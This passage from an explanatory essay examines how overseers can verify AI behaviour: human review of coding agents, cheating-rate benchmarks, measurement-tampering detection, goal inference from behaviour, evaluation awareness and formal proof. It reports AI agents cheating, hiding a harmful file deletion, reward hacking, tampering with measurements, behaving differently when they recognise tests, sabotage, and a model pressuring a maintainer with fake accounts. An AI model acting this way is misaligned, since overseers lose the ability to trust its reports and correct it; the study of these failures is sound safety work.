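The designers are unlikely to know this much in practice, since nobody has a full list of the features that people care about. Lang and Forré therefore consider a substitute model that can reproduce every combination of values and feedback that the true one can. If the substitute is complete, it recovers the right evaluation. They suggest building one from a large AI model's internal representations but have not tested this. The strengths λᵢ(ξ) also describe real events in human terms, so assuming that the designers know them means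 assuming that much of the translation problem has been solved.

Teaching an AI more about what its overseers want doesn't let them verify what it has done. For example, an AI may have learned that leaks are bad, but its overseers still can't tell whether it leaked anything this week.

### Evaluators who saw success where there was none

Lang and Forré describe a 2017 experiment in which developers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by having people rate videos of its attempts. The evaluators rewarded the hand when it hovered in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle it sometimes looked as though the hand was holding the ball. Lang and Forré also cite 2024 work by Wen and colleagues, in which language models misled people who had limited time or skill to check answers and programs into thinking the models performed better than they did.

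Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, ran a controlled study of people overseeing a coding agent, an AI that writes and edits programs by itself. The 36 participants all knew some Python, and each completed six tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it contained an error that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code passed the checks but had a silent defect that broke one of the requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, edit it and question the agent.

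Participants fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they caught one, so it was a poor guide to whether the code was right. The time they spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

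A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom said they checked less once a system had done well. A long run of apparent successes is a reason to trust a system only if people would have noticed its failures, and the run itself can make them less likely to notice them.

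The participants were mostly intermediate programmers working in a laboratory. Professional reviewers might do better, though experts can also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Neither study involved an AI that was trying to hide its mistakes.

### How often agents cheat

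How much these misses matter depends on how often an AI's work only appears to succeed. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report this. Someone who checked only the free space would have seen a success, like the factory's overseers, who saw only the diamonds.

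The 20 models that Gray Swan tested cheated at widely different rates. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These estimates are rough. For example, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs.

These rates show how little a weak review adds. Let p be the rate at which an agent cheats, c the chance that a reviewer catches a cheat, and f the chance that the reviewer rejects honest work. If the reviewer approves a piece of work, the chance that the agent cheated on it is

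p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The table uses the experts' figures from *EduPanel* (c = 44% and f = 10%) only as an illustration, because those experts were judging a different kind of work.

| Agent | Cheating rate | Chance that approved work involved cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 51% |

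An overseer who approves GPT-6.2 Astra's work can be fairly confident in it, mostly because that agent rarely cheats and only slightly because of the review. So the overseer needs to know how often the agent cheats on tasks like the one under review. Gray Swan could measure this rate because its researchers designed the scenarios and knew what would count as cheating. For a new kind of task, overseers may not know what counts as cheating.

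The rate can also vary widely with circumstances. The evaluator METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one early set of software tasks, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026).

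Whether an AI cheats can also depend on the other agents around it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. When agents learned that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. Some of these agents rarely cheated when they worked alone, so testing them alone would have underestimated how often they would cheat in a team.

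### Tampering with the measurements

The agent that deleted another team's file did not interfere with its overseers' instruments. In *measurement tampering*, by contrast, an AI makes several measurements show success when the outcome they are supposed to measure has not happened. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets to test whether anyone could detect this after the fact.

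One dataset is a miniature version of the vault that Christiano, Cotra and Xu imagined. Each example is a short computer program that starts with a diamond in a vault. Some of the code represents a robber and some a protector. The three measurements taken afterwards are the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed list of contents includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the robber takes the diamond, but the protector has already put in a rock of equal hardness and rewritten the vault's code so that it always reports the right shine and prints "Diamond". All three measurements therefore indicate success even though the diamond is gone.

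The other datasets contain stories about an AI with a profit target that may deceive its auditors, pieces of text modified according to complicated rules, and computer functions that may pass their tests without being correct. Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, where some successes are fake and the overseers don't know which. Roger and colleagues trained language models to predict the measurements, then tried to turn them into detectors of fake successes without using the truth about any untrusted example. They scored each detector by its AUROC, which here is the chance that it rates a random real success above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

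Their most interesting technique exploits tampering that only partly works. If two sensors report a diamond and one doesn't, something odd has probably happened. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to tell these inconsistent cases from trusted ones, hoping it would also detect tampering that had succeeded on every sensor. It was the best method on the stories and beat the baselines on the modified texts, but on both it fell well short of a detector trained on the true answers. It was one of four techniques that beat the baselines on the vault programs, but it did worse than the baselines on the computer functions, the most realistic of the four datasets.

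Roger and colleagues wrote or prompted the tampering instead of training an AI to do it, so an AI that had learned to tamper might leave different traces. Later work on a related problem suggests that such detectors may not transfer well. Researchers at the nonprofit lab EleutherAI trained models to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice" and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with "Bob". They tried to detect from a model's internal activity which way it was answering. *mad research update* reports an average AUROC of 0.95. But when the team repeated the work with a different model, the results on tasks other than arithmetic were much worse, and *mad research update 2* calls the findings discouraging.

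Overseers can also use one AI to look for cheating by another. *RH-Detect* (2026) tested six language models as detectors. The best had an AUROC of 0.96 and the weakest 0.82. The stronger detectors were nearly perfect at recognising agents that had tampered with their own rewards but did worst on a small set of cases in which agents had exploited flaws in their environment.

### More sensors and later checks

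One obvious response is to add instruments and wait for later evidence, and this is often enough. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose Volkswagen's software by measuring its cars' emissions with portable equipment on the road, where the software did not detect a test. In the factory, the overseers could send every batch of stones to a laboratory before selling it. The laboratory would recognise moissanite, and the delay would matter little.

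A new sensor, like a second ontology map, adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the existing ones. In Roger and colleagues' vault, rewriting the code that prints the contents affects only one measurement, but some programs swap the whole vault for a fake with similar properties, which can corrupt all three measurements. When tampering succeeds on some sensors and fails on others, the sensors disagree, which gives overseers a reason to investigate.

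Hidden tests are an extra sensor that takes little effort to add. In Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld's *EvilGenie* (2025), coding agents worked in a folder where they could read and edit the tests. The researchers secretly held back a random 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten. An agent that had only memorised the visible answers would probably fail these. However, an AI judge was already very good at recognising clear cases of cheating, and the hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

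A new sensor must also change what the overseers believe. If a monitor reported groundwater pollution in tonnes of solvent, the factory's overseers would learn when leaks happen, and their reaction would reveal how much they mind. Laser data that a drone's operator can't interpret doesn't show the operator what is happening, so it can't prompt a reaction that reveals how much the operator minds.

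Later evidence can improve people's judgement as well as their information. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed before they started the next three. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though some of the improvement may have come from practice, since there was no comparison group that didn't see the results. Checks during the work can also help. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) found that human checks at several stages of AI-assisted social science sharply reduced critical failures. But a substantial share of the projects still had designs that could not support their causal conclusions, which is hard to judge from a finished paper.

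Waiting for outcomes works only when the harm can be undone and the AI can't interfere with the evidence in the meantime. Harm can also build up during the wait. An AI that makes 1,000 decisions a day will have made 90,000 by the time a three-month check on the first one is finished. Overseers can limit this risk by allowing only a few decisions at first and more as results arrive, but they then lose much of the AI's speed. If the harm appeared as slowly as that of diethylstilbestrol, they would have to wait more than twenty years.

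People also install sensors only for harms they have thought of. They installed the groundwater monitor because someone knew that solvents leak. An AI that describes the world in unfamiliar terms may find ways of making diamond that have side effects no human concept yet covers. The overseers might care a great deal about such an effect if they understood it, but until then they would have no reason to build a sensor for it.

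## Inferring the AI's goal from its behaviour

A single batch of diamonds is weak evidence of the crystal factory AI's goal, but a long pattern of choices seems much better. If the AI keeps choosing whatever makes diamond as the gas, the furnace and the orders change, its overseers might conclude that its goal is to make diamond.

### One policy, many goals

An agent's *policy* is the rule that fixes its action in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could infer from someone's policy about what that person wants. They grant the observer perfect knowledge of the policy and the environment, so further watching would add nothing. They then divide the agent into two parts. The *reward function* R scores each action in each situation, and the *planner* p turns a reward function into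 a policy. All of the agent's skill, bias and error belongs to the planner. A planner and a reward function fit the observed policy π if

p(R) = π.

The observer knows the policy π and has to work out both the planner p and the reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner. The proof is short because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces π.

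Suppose that the factory's AI has two buttons. One makes a kilogram of diamond, the other makes a kilogram of moissanite, and the AI always presses the diamond button. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for diamond | Reward for moissanite | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| It seeks diamond | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward |
| It dislikes diamond but plans backwards | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward |
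| It acts from habit | 0 | 0 | Always presses the diamond button |

The backwards explanation generalizes to any planner p. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward as its negative. If p and a reward function R fit the policy, then so do −p and −R, because the two minus signs cancel.

Giving the AI more options would not reveal whether it plans backwards. If engineers added a button that makes two kilograms of diamond, an AI that seeks diamond and an AI that dislikes diamond but plans backwards would both press it. Only an AI acting from habit might keep pressing the old button.

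The difference matters even if the behaviour is identical, because overseers see only a sample of the AI's behaviour and use its supposed goal to predict the rest. An observer who knew the whole policy could predict everything the AI would do without attributing any goal to it. Developers also modify their systems, and if someone corrected the backwards AI's planning but left its reward alone, it would start to avoid diamond.

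The difference matters even more for a machine meant to serve a person by maximising the reward it has inferred. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much value as it could lose.

Armstrong and Mindermann write about human preferences, but the argument so far applies to any agent with a policy, including a neural network. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a related result that covers systems as simple as thermostats. For any system that behaves deterministically, they can describe an imaginary environment and goal for which its behaviour is the only optimal one. In one such environment, the system loses all chance of success if it ever departs from its actual behaviour. They suspect that such a description would rarely help to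 explain a real agent. But since one always exists, finding a goal that fits an AI's behaviour is not in itself evidence that the AI has that goal.

### Why simplicity does not help

Planning backwards seems far-fetched, and scientists usually deal with far-fetched explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces its planner and reward function. By this measure, a backwards explanation is almost as simple as the original, since its program needs only two extra minus signs.

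The habit explanation is even simpler. Any explanation that fits the behaviour must contain enough information to generate the policy, and the habit explanation contains almost nothing else. The same is true of the explanation that the agent gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 for anything else.

The explanation of a human's behaviour that most people would find sensible is probably more complex than these. It would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and one person may give different answers on different occasions. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of their argument as a conjecture. Their results also depend on the programming language, because someone could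 design a language in which the right explanation has the shortest program.

The conjecture is less convincing for an AI, which may have fewer peculiar biases. If an AI consists of a good search procedure and a short statement of its goal, that description may be about as short as any other. Preferring the simplest explanation would then not favour a false one, but it would leave the true explanation tied with its rivals, including the backwards explanation.

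To break the tie, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot supply them. People often agree about what someone wants and where they have gone wrong, so they must share some of these assumptions. It is natural to assume that a capable AI usually chooses actions that its world model predicts will serve its goal. This rules out planning backwards, but it doesn't distinguish an AI that aims at diamond from one that aims at stones that pass the probe.

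### Recovering a world model from behaviour

Competence also makes a different inference possible. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that if an AI is good at achieving the goals it is given, an observer can recover an accurate model of its environment from its policy alone. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it always has at least two actions.
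- The probabilities of moving between states never change, and the agent sees the current state in full.
- For every goal made up of at most n successive sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Overseers can offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which one it pursues. For example, they could tell the factory's AI that it will succeed if it correctly bets on whether more than k of the next 100 stones will be flawless. An AI that expects about 70 flawless stones will bet on "more than k" when k is 50 and against it when k is 90. The overseers can vary k to find where the AI switches, which reveals its estimate.

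Let P be the true probability that a certain action leads from one state to another, and let P̂ be the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. The error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The table gives the largest possible error when P is 0.5.

| Sub-goals in the longest goals (n) | Error if δ = 10% | Error if δ = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

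Even an agent that is only a tenth as likely to succeed as the best possible agent must have learned an accurate model if its goals are long enough. The bound is much less useful for rare events. If P is 0.001, n is 101 and δ is 10%, the error could be as large as 0.0047, almost five times P. An AI can therefore meet the theorem's conditions with a very poor estimate of the probability of a fault that occurs once in a thousand runs.

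Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour by such an agent reveals nothing about the environment's transition probabilities. They also tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents in this test failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error in the estimated probabilities was low and fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

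The method is promising for overseers of an opaque AI because it can be used without looking inside the network and returns predictions about states the overseers have named themselves. However, the theorem assumes that the agent sees everything relevant, and Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn about latent variables, such as the bonds inside a stone. The theorem also assumes that the AI successfully pursues the goals people give it, which is close to what the overseers wanted to verify.

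### A circle of goals and beliefs

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers an agent's goal from its behaviour when the environment is known. Most methods assume that the agent acts optimally or makes only random mistakes. Even under these assumptions, the observer may have to see the agent in several environments to determine its reward function, and can never determine the function's scale, because the scale doesn't affect the agent's choices.

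| Task | What it starts from | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | World model and goal | Policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Policy and world model | Goal |
| Extracting a world model | Policy and goal | World model |

If both the AI's goal and its world model are unknown, an overseer can't determine either from behaviour alone. Suppose the factory's AI always draws gas from the left-hand tank. It may be trying to make diamond and believe that this tank holds pure methane, or it may be trying to make moissanite and believe that the tank contains silicon. An overseer who knew either the AI's goal or its beliefs could infer the other. McGregor and colleagues describe the same circularity, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, notes that nobody can recover both from behaviour, even in principle, without further assumptions.

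Experience can partly resolve this circularity. If gas from the left-hand tank produces diamond every day and the AI sees the results, it is hard to argue that the AI is trying to make moissanite and still believes the tank contains silicon. This reasoning assumes that the AI learns from what it sees, and it applies only to situations the AI has already experienced.

### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

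In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how much observers can infer about an AI if they assume it is *grounded* in an environment, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions there. They also assume that the AI maximises expected utility according to its own world model, and that observers can see how much utility it obtains. In practice, people often misjudge results. The observers don't know the AI's world model, so they have to consider every model that fits what they have seen.

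In one of their examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, to make as many patients healthy as it can. Of every 100 patients, 40 have blood pressure at a particular level. Treatment A works for all 40, and treatment B works for only 20 of them. The doctors are considering using the AI for people who take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level. They want to know which treatment the AI will choose.

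For the 40 patients who were already at that level, A helps 20 more than B. Nobody has seen how the other 60 respond at that level, so the AI's model might predict that A works for all of them and B for none, or the reverse. Across all 100 patients, the AI may believe that A would help as many as 80 more than B, or as many as 40 fewer, so the doctors cannot rule out either treatment.

The doctors can predict the AI's choice if the new environment is closer to the old one. Suppose that 80 of the 100 patients had already been at that level and the success rates there were the same. A would then lead by 40 among patients whose responses are known, and the other 20 could not reverse the result. The doctors would know that the AI will choose A, even without knowing its world model. With these success rates, the prediction requires more than two-thirds of the patients to be at that level already.

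Weaker assumptions give wider bounds. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the AI's probabilities to be slightly wrong, the greatest possible disadvantage of A grew from 40 patients in 100 to 55. They also considered an AI that pursues its own notion of health instead of the measure its designers intended. If the AI's notion indicates health in at least 90% of the cases where the official measure does, the disadvantage could be as large as 64 in 100. If nothing is known about how the two are related, it could be all 100, so past behaviour supports no prediction.

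If the AI learns that its environment has changed but nobody knows how it has changed, observers also cannot rule out any decision the AI might make. Even in a familiar environment, an AI's behaviour does not reveal all of its beliefs. For instance, any behaviour is consistent with the AI believing that its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well if they had belonged to another group.

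### Whether goals depend on the observer

The discussion so far has assumed that the AI has a definite goal, even if it is hard to find. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure an agent's goals objectively. They imagine a mouse in a maze that heads towards some cheese. It may want that particular piece or any cheese, it may want to eat the cheese now or later, or it may only want to stop being hungry. An observer can always add another condition to the supposed goal, and the mouse's behaviour may not show whether the condition belongs there.

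In another version, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so wandering at random is as effective as pursuing the black hole deliberately. Whether the mouse counts as seeking the black hole depends on how the observer models its choices. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well the observer's model fits the system rather than a property of the system itself. They would prefer to study how AI systems behave in realistic simulations, without first trying to identify the systems' goals.

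This is a good argument against expecting behaviour to reveal one precise and final description of a goal, but it doesn't show that all descriptions are equally good. "It aims at diamond" and "it aims at stones that pass the probe" lead to different predictions about what the AI will do when silicon enters the gas, and a trial run could prove one of them wrong. If two descriptions give the same predictions for every situation the factory could face, the overseers have no practical need to choose between them. Rajcic and Søgaard are themselves open to using measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, provided people make the underlying assumptions clear.

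### When the AI recognises a test

A trial run can settle such a question only if the AI behaves as it would outside the trial. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. An AI that makes diamond only when it suspects a test will behave, in every test it recognises, like an AI that aims to make diamond.

According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the term "evaluation awareness" comes from a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, who asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview during behavioural tests. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without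 writing this in its reasoning. Some of the tests whose results matter most are those that check whether the model would resist shutdown and those that give it a lot of autonomy, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that such suspicions rose sharply in both.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) emphasises that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it or acting on it. But recognition can affect behaviour. In 2025 experiments that the paper cites, Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal representations of being tested, which changed how the models responded to harmful requests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned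 being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

Suppose an AI recognises a random share r of its tests and always behaves well in those. Overseers then need about 3,000/(1 − r) clean tests to get the same assurance as from 3,000 clean audits of random jobs. That is about 4,200 tests if r is 29% and 30,000 if r is 90%, and no number is enough if the AI recognises every test. The average recognition rate understates the problem if the AI recognises the most important tests more often than the rest.

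The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often models continued an attempt at sabotage. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 4% and Claude Opus 4.6 3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. The institute advises caution, partly because models are getting better at recognising tests. Opus 4.7 may have been less inclined to sabotage, or more aware of being tested.

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Another of the institute's tests, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the situation in simulations. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

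Such answers could help to show what the model believed without first assuming what its goal was. If the model believed that its attack would harm real people and attacked anyway, this is evidence that avoiding the harm was not its priority. The inference is uncertain because a model may judge a situation differently during a task than when asked about it.

AISI (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less often in the simulations but said more often that they were being tested. Better training and awareness of the test could each explain the lower attack rate, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which one does.

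### Limiting risk without identifying the goal

Overseers may not need to know an AI's exact goal if they can establish that it won't do certain things. An AI that aims to make diamond and one that aims to make stones that pass the probe would both avoid turning the methane into graphite, so the overseers can expect not to get graphite even if they don't know which goal the AI has. Similarly, Bellot and colleagues' bounds exclude a decision when some alternative is better according to every world model that fits the evidence.

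Varied tests make this approach more powerful. In the medical example, the doctors could run a trial in which patients of all kinds take the second drug. The AI would learn how well each treatment works at the new blood pressure, and doctors who saw the same results could predict its choice. The factory's overseers could supply gas that contains silicon for a week and send every stone to a laboratory. If the AI adjusted the process to keep making diamond, they could stop worrying about one of the most plausible rival goals. Armstrong and Mindermann also hope that a few assumptions about an agent's planner and reward function, plus enough data, would let an observer infer the rest.

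These assumptions are much weaker than knowledge of the AI's goal, and overseers can check some of them. They can test whether the AI predicts the effects of its actions correctly. They can also measure how well it distinguishes tests from real work by giving it examples of both and rewarding correct answers. However, an AI could hide this ability by deliberately answering incorrectly.

Some situations are too dangerous to test. Overseers cannot safely give an AI control of a real power grid to see whether it abuses that control, and the AI may recognise a simulated grid. For these situations, they have to rely on some connection between the AI's goal and the results its training rewarded, like the 90% agreement between the two notions of health. They cannot measure that agreement by watching the AI, because its own notion of health never appears in the data. Evidence for the agreement would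 have to come from how people designed and trained the AI, or from what they can find inside it.

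## Inspecting the design: objectives, specifications and proofs

Overseers who cannot read an AI's model of the world can still read what its designers wrote. For the crystal factory's AI, that includes the architecture (the size of the network and how its parts connect), the training data, the *training objective* (the score that training raises), and perhaps a written specification of how the AI should behave. Training set the network's weights, billions of numbers that nobody chose. Those weights contain the AI's world model and any goal it has.

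### A known objective and an unknown goal

Suppose the objective gives one point for each kilogram of diamond. An AI trained on it may not have the goal of making diamond, because the training program only uses the objective to decide how to change the weights. It measures the score, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have raised the score, and repeats this many times. The finished network need not contain the objective or anything that represents diamond. If two sets of weights would score equally well on the training data, which one emerges depends on things other than the objective, such as the starting weights and how easily the network can learn the rule each set implements.

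The standard example of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In experiments published in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for getting the coin, which was exactly what they wanted it to do. The coin was at the far right of every training level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the right-hand end of the level.

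Nobody could have found the problem by reading the objective, because the objective was correct, but someone who looked through the training levels might have noticed that the coin never moved. Similarly, the factory's purchase records would show that the AI trained only on pure methane, so making diamond and passing the probe always coincided. Overseers can therefore learn more from the data than from the objective, but they will only notice coincidences between things they have concepts for.

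Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that if part of a system does not derive from the system's requirements, safety engineers must justify it by showing that it has no unacceptable effect. In conventional software, such parts might be a few unused functions in a library. Trained networks fit this rule badly because nobody derived any of their weights from a requirement, so engineers would have to justify all of them.

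### Checking a proof without following it

Verification does not always require understanding. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. It can be written in one line:

If ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

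The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that it was correct, and nobody had to follow the argument first. Rubinstein (2026) published a 265-page guide for human readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, on November 22, but it was an unfinished draft that relied on 13 unproved assumptions. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent program checked the full proof in less than 28 minutes.

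The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out the grounds for the certification:

1. Experts had already checked that Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis was the right one.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
4. Several checking programs, by different authors, accepted the proof.

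A checking program tests whether the rules of logic allow each step of a proof, regardless of why the step is useful. It rejects the whole proof if any step breaks a rule, so a longer proof takes more time to check but isn't necessarily less certain. People therefore need to trust only the one-line statement being proved, the definitions behind it and the small checking program.

Even a small program can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's checkers in 2026, and that some people feared an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner has not seen an AI do this unless someone asked it to. He still built a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement. It was one of the programs that accepted Alpöge's proof.

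People still have to read the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

For all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. People would soon notice the mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is easier to overlook. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. In around 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

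Some statements are also very long once they include their definitions. To know exactly what an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups proves, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully.

### What a proof about a diamond would need

"The diamond is still here" is as short as the Riemann hypothesis, but no library of formal definitions covers its terms. Someone would have to decide, for example, whether the claim is true if a thief has replaced the diamond with an identical one. "The patient is well" is harder to define. Doctors can define a normal range for blood pressure, but a patient whose readings are all normal may still be in pain. Doctors and patients may also disagree about what counts as being well, so there may be no definition for experts to certify.

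Rubinstein found that the Riemann proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. A proof that the diamond is still in the vault would also need premises about the physical world. It might assume that the camera shows what is in front of it, that nobody has a second key and that the walls are solid. The checking program could confirm that the conclusion follows from these premises, but not that they are true. If someone had copied the key, a valid proof could conclude that the diamond was safe when it was gone. So a proof that passes every check is much weaker evidence about a vault than about prime numbers.

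### Guaranteed-safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a family of methods called *guaranteed-safe AI*, which would apply formal proof to systems that act in the world. Each has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

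In the crystal factory, the world model might give the probability of each kind of stone for every gas mixture and furnace setting. The specification might limit the chance that a day's production contains any moissanite. If π is the program that controls the furnace and M is the world model, the verifier would have to prove that

P_M(violation | π) ≤ ε,

where ε is the highest acceptable probability of breaking the specification. Let d be the largest difference between the probability that M gives to any event and the event's real probability when π controls the furnace. Then

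P_real(violation | π) ≤ ε + d.

If ε is one in a million but d could be as large as 1%, the overseers can be sure only that the real risk is no more than about 1%. A better proof would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the model.

The method is attractive because overseers don't have to understand how the AI found the control program. An opaque AI could propose the program and the proof, and a small checker could examine both, as it could examine a proposed proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

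Producing proofs has become much easier since 2024. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) notes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres, took people about 20 work-years and ran to some 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines in 11 days to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests that AI could also make it practical to verify much more of the software that AI systems run on.

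This progress changed the plans of Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple directed at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme had planned to invest in specialised AI systems that would use its mathematical tools. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) announced that it would expand the tools instead, because general AI models had improved faster than expected. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the tools should let large numbers of AI agents produce formally verified work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page adds that the programme will apply them to cybersecurity.

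Writing the specification and the world model has proved harder. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed 38 studies of formal verification for agents built on language models. AI systems that translated ordinary language into formal specifications usually got the syntax right but often failed to capture the meaning. A proof based on such a specification may give false assurance. The most mature methods monitor an agent as it works, but they can guarantee only its next few steps at most.

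*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety as a research priority but acknowledges that accurate world models with formal guarantees are still hard to build. It also describes turning part of what a network has learned into verified code. This would work only for some kinds of knowledge. For example, a physicist can write a program to steer a rocket, but she can't write one that recognises her mother the way she does.

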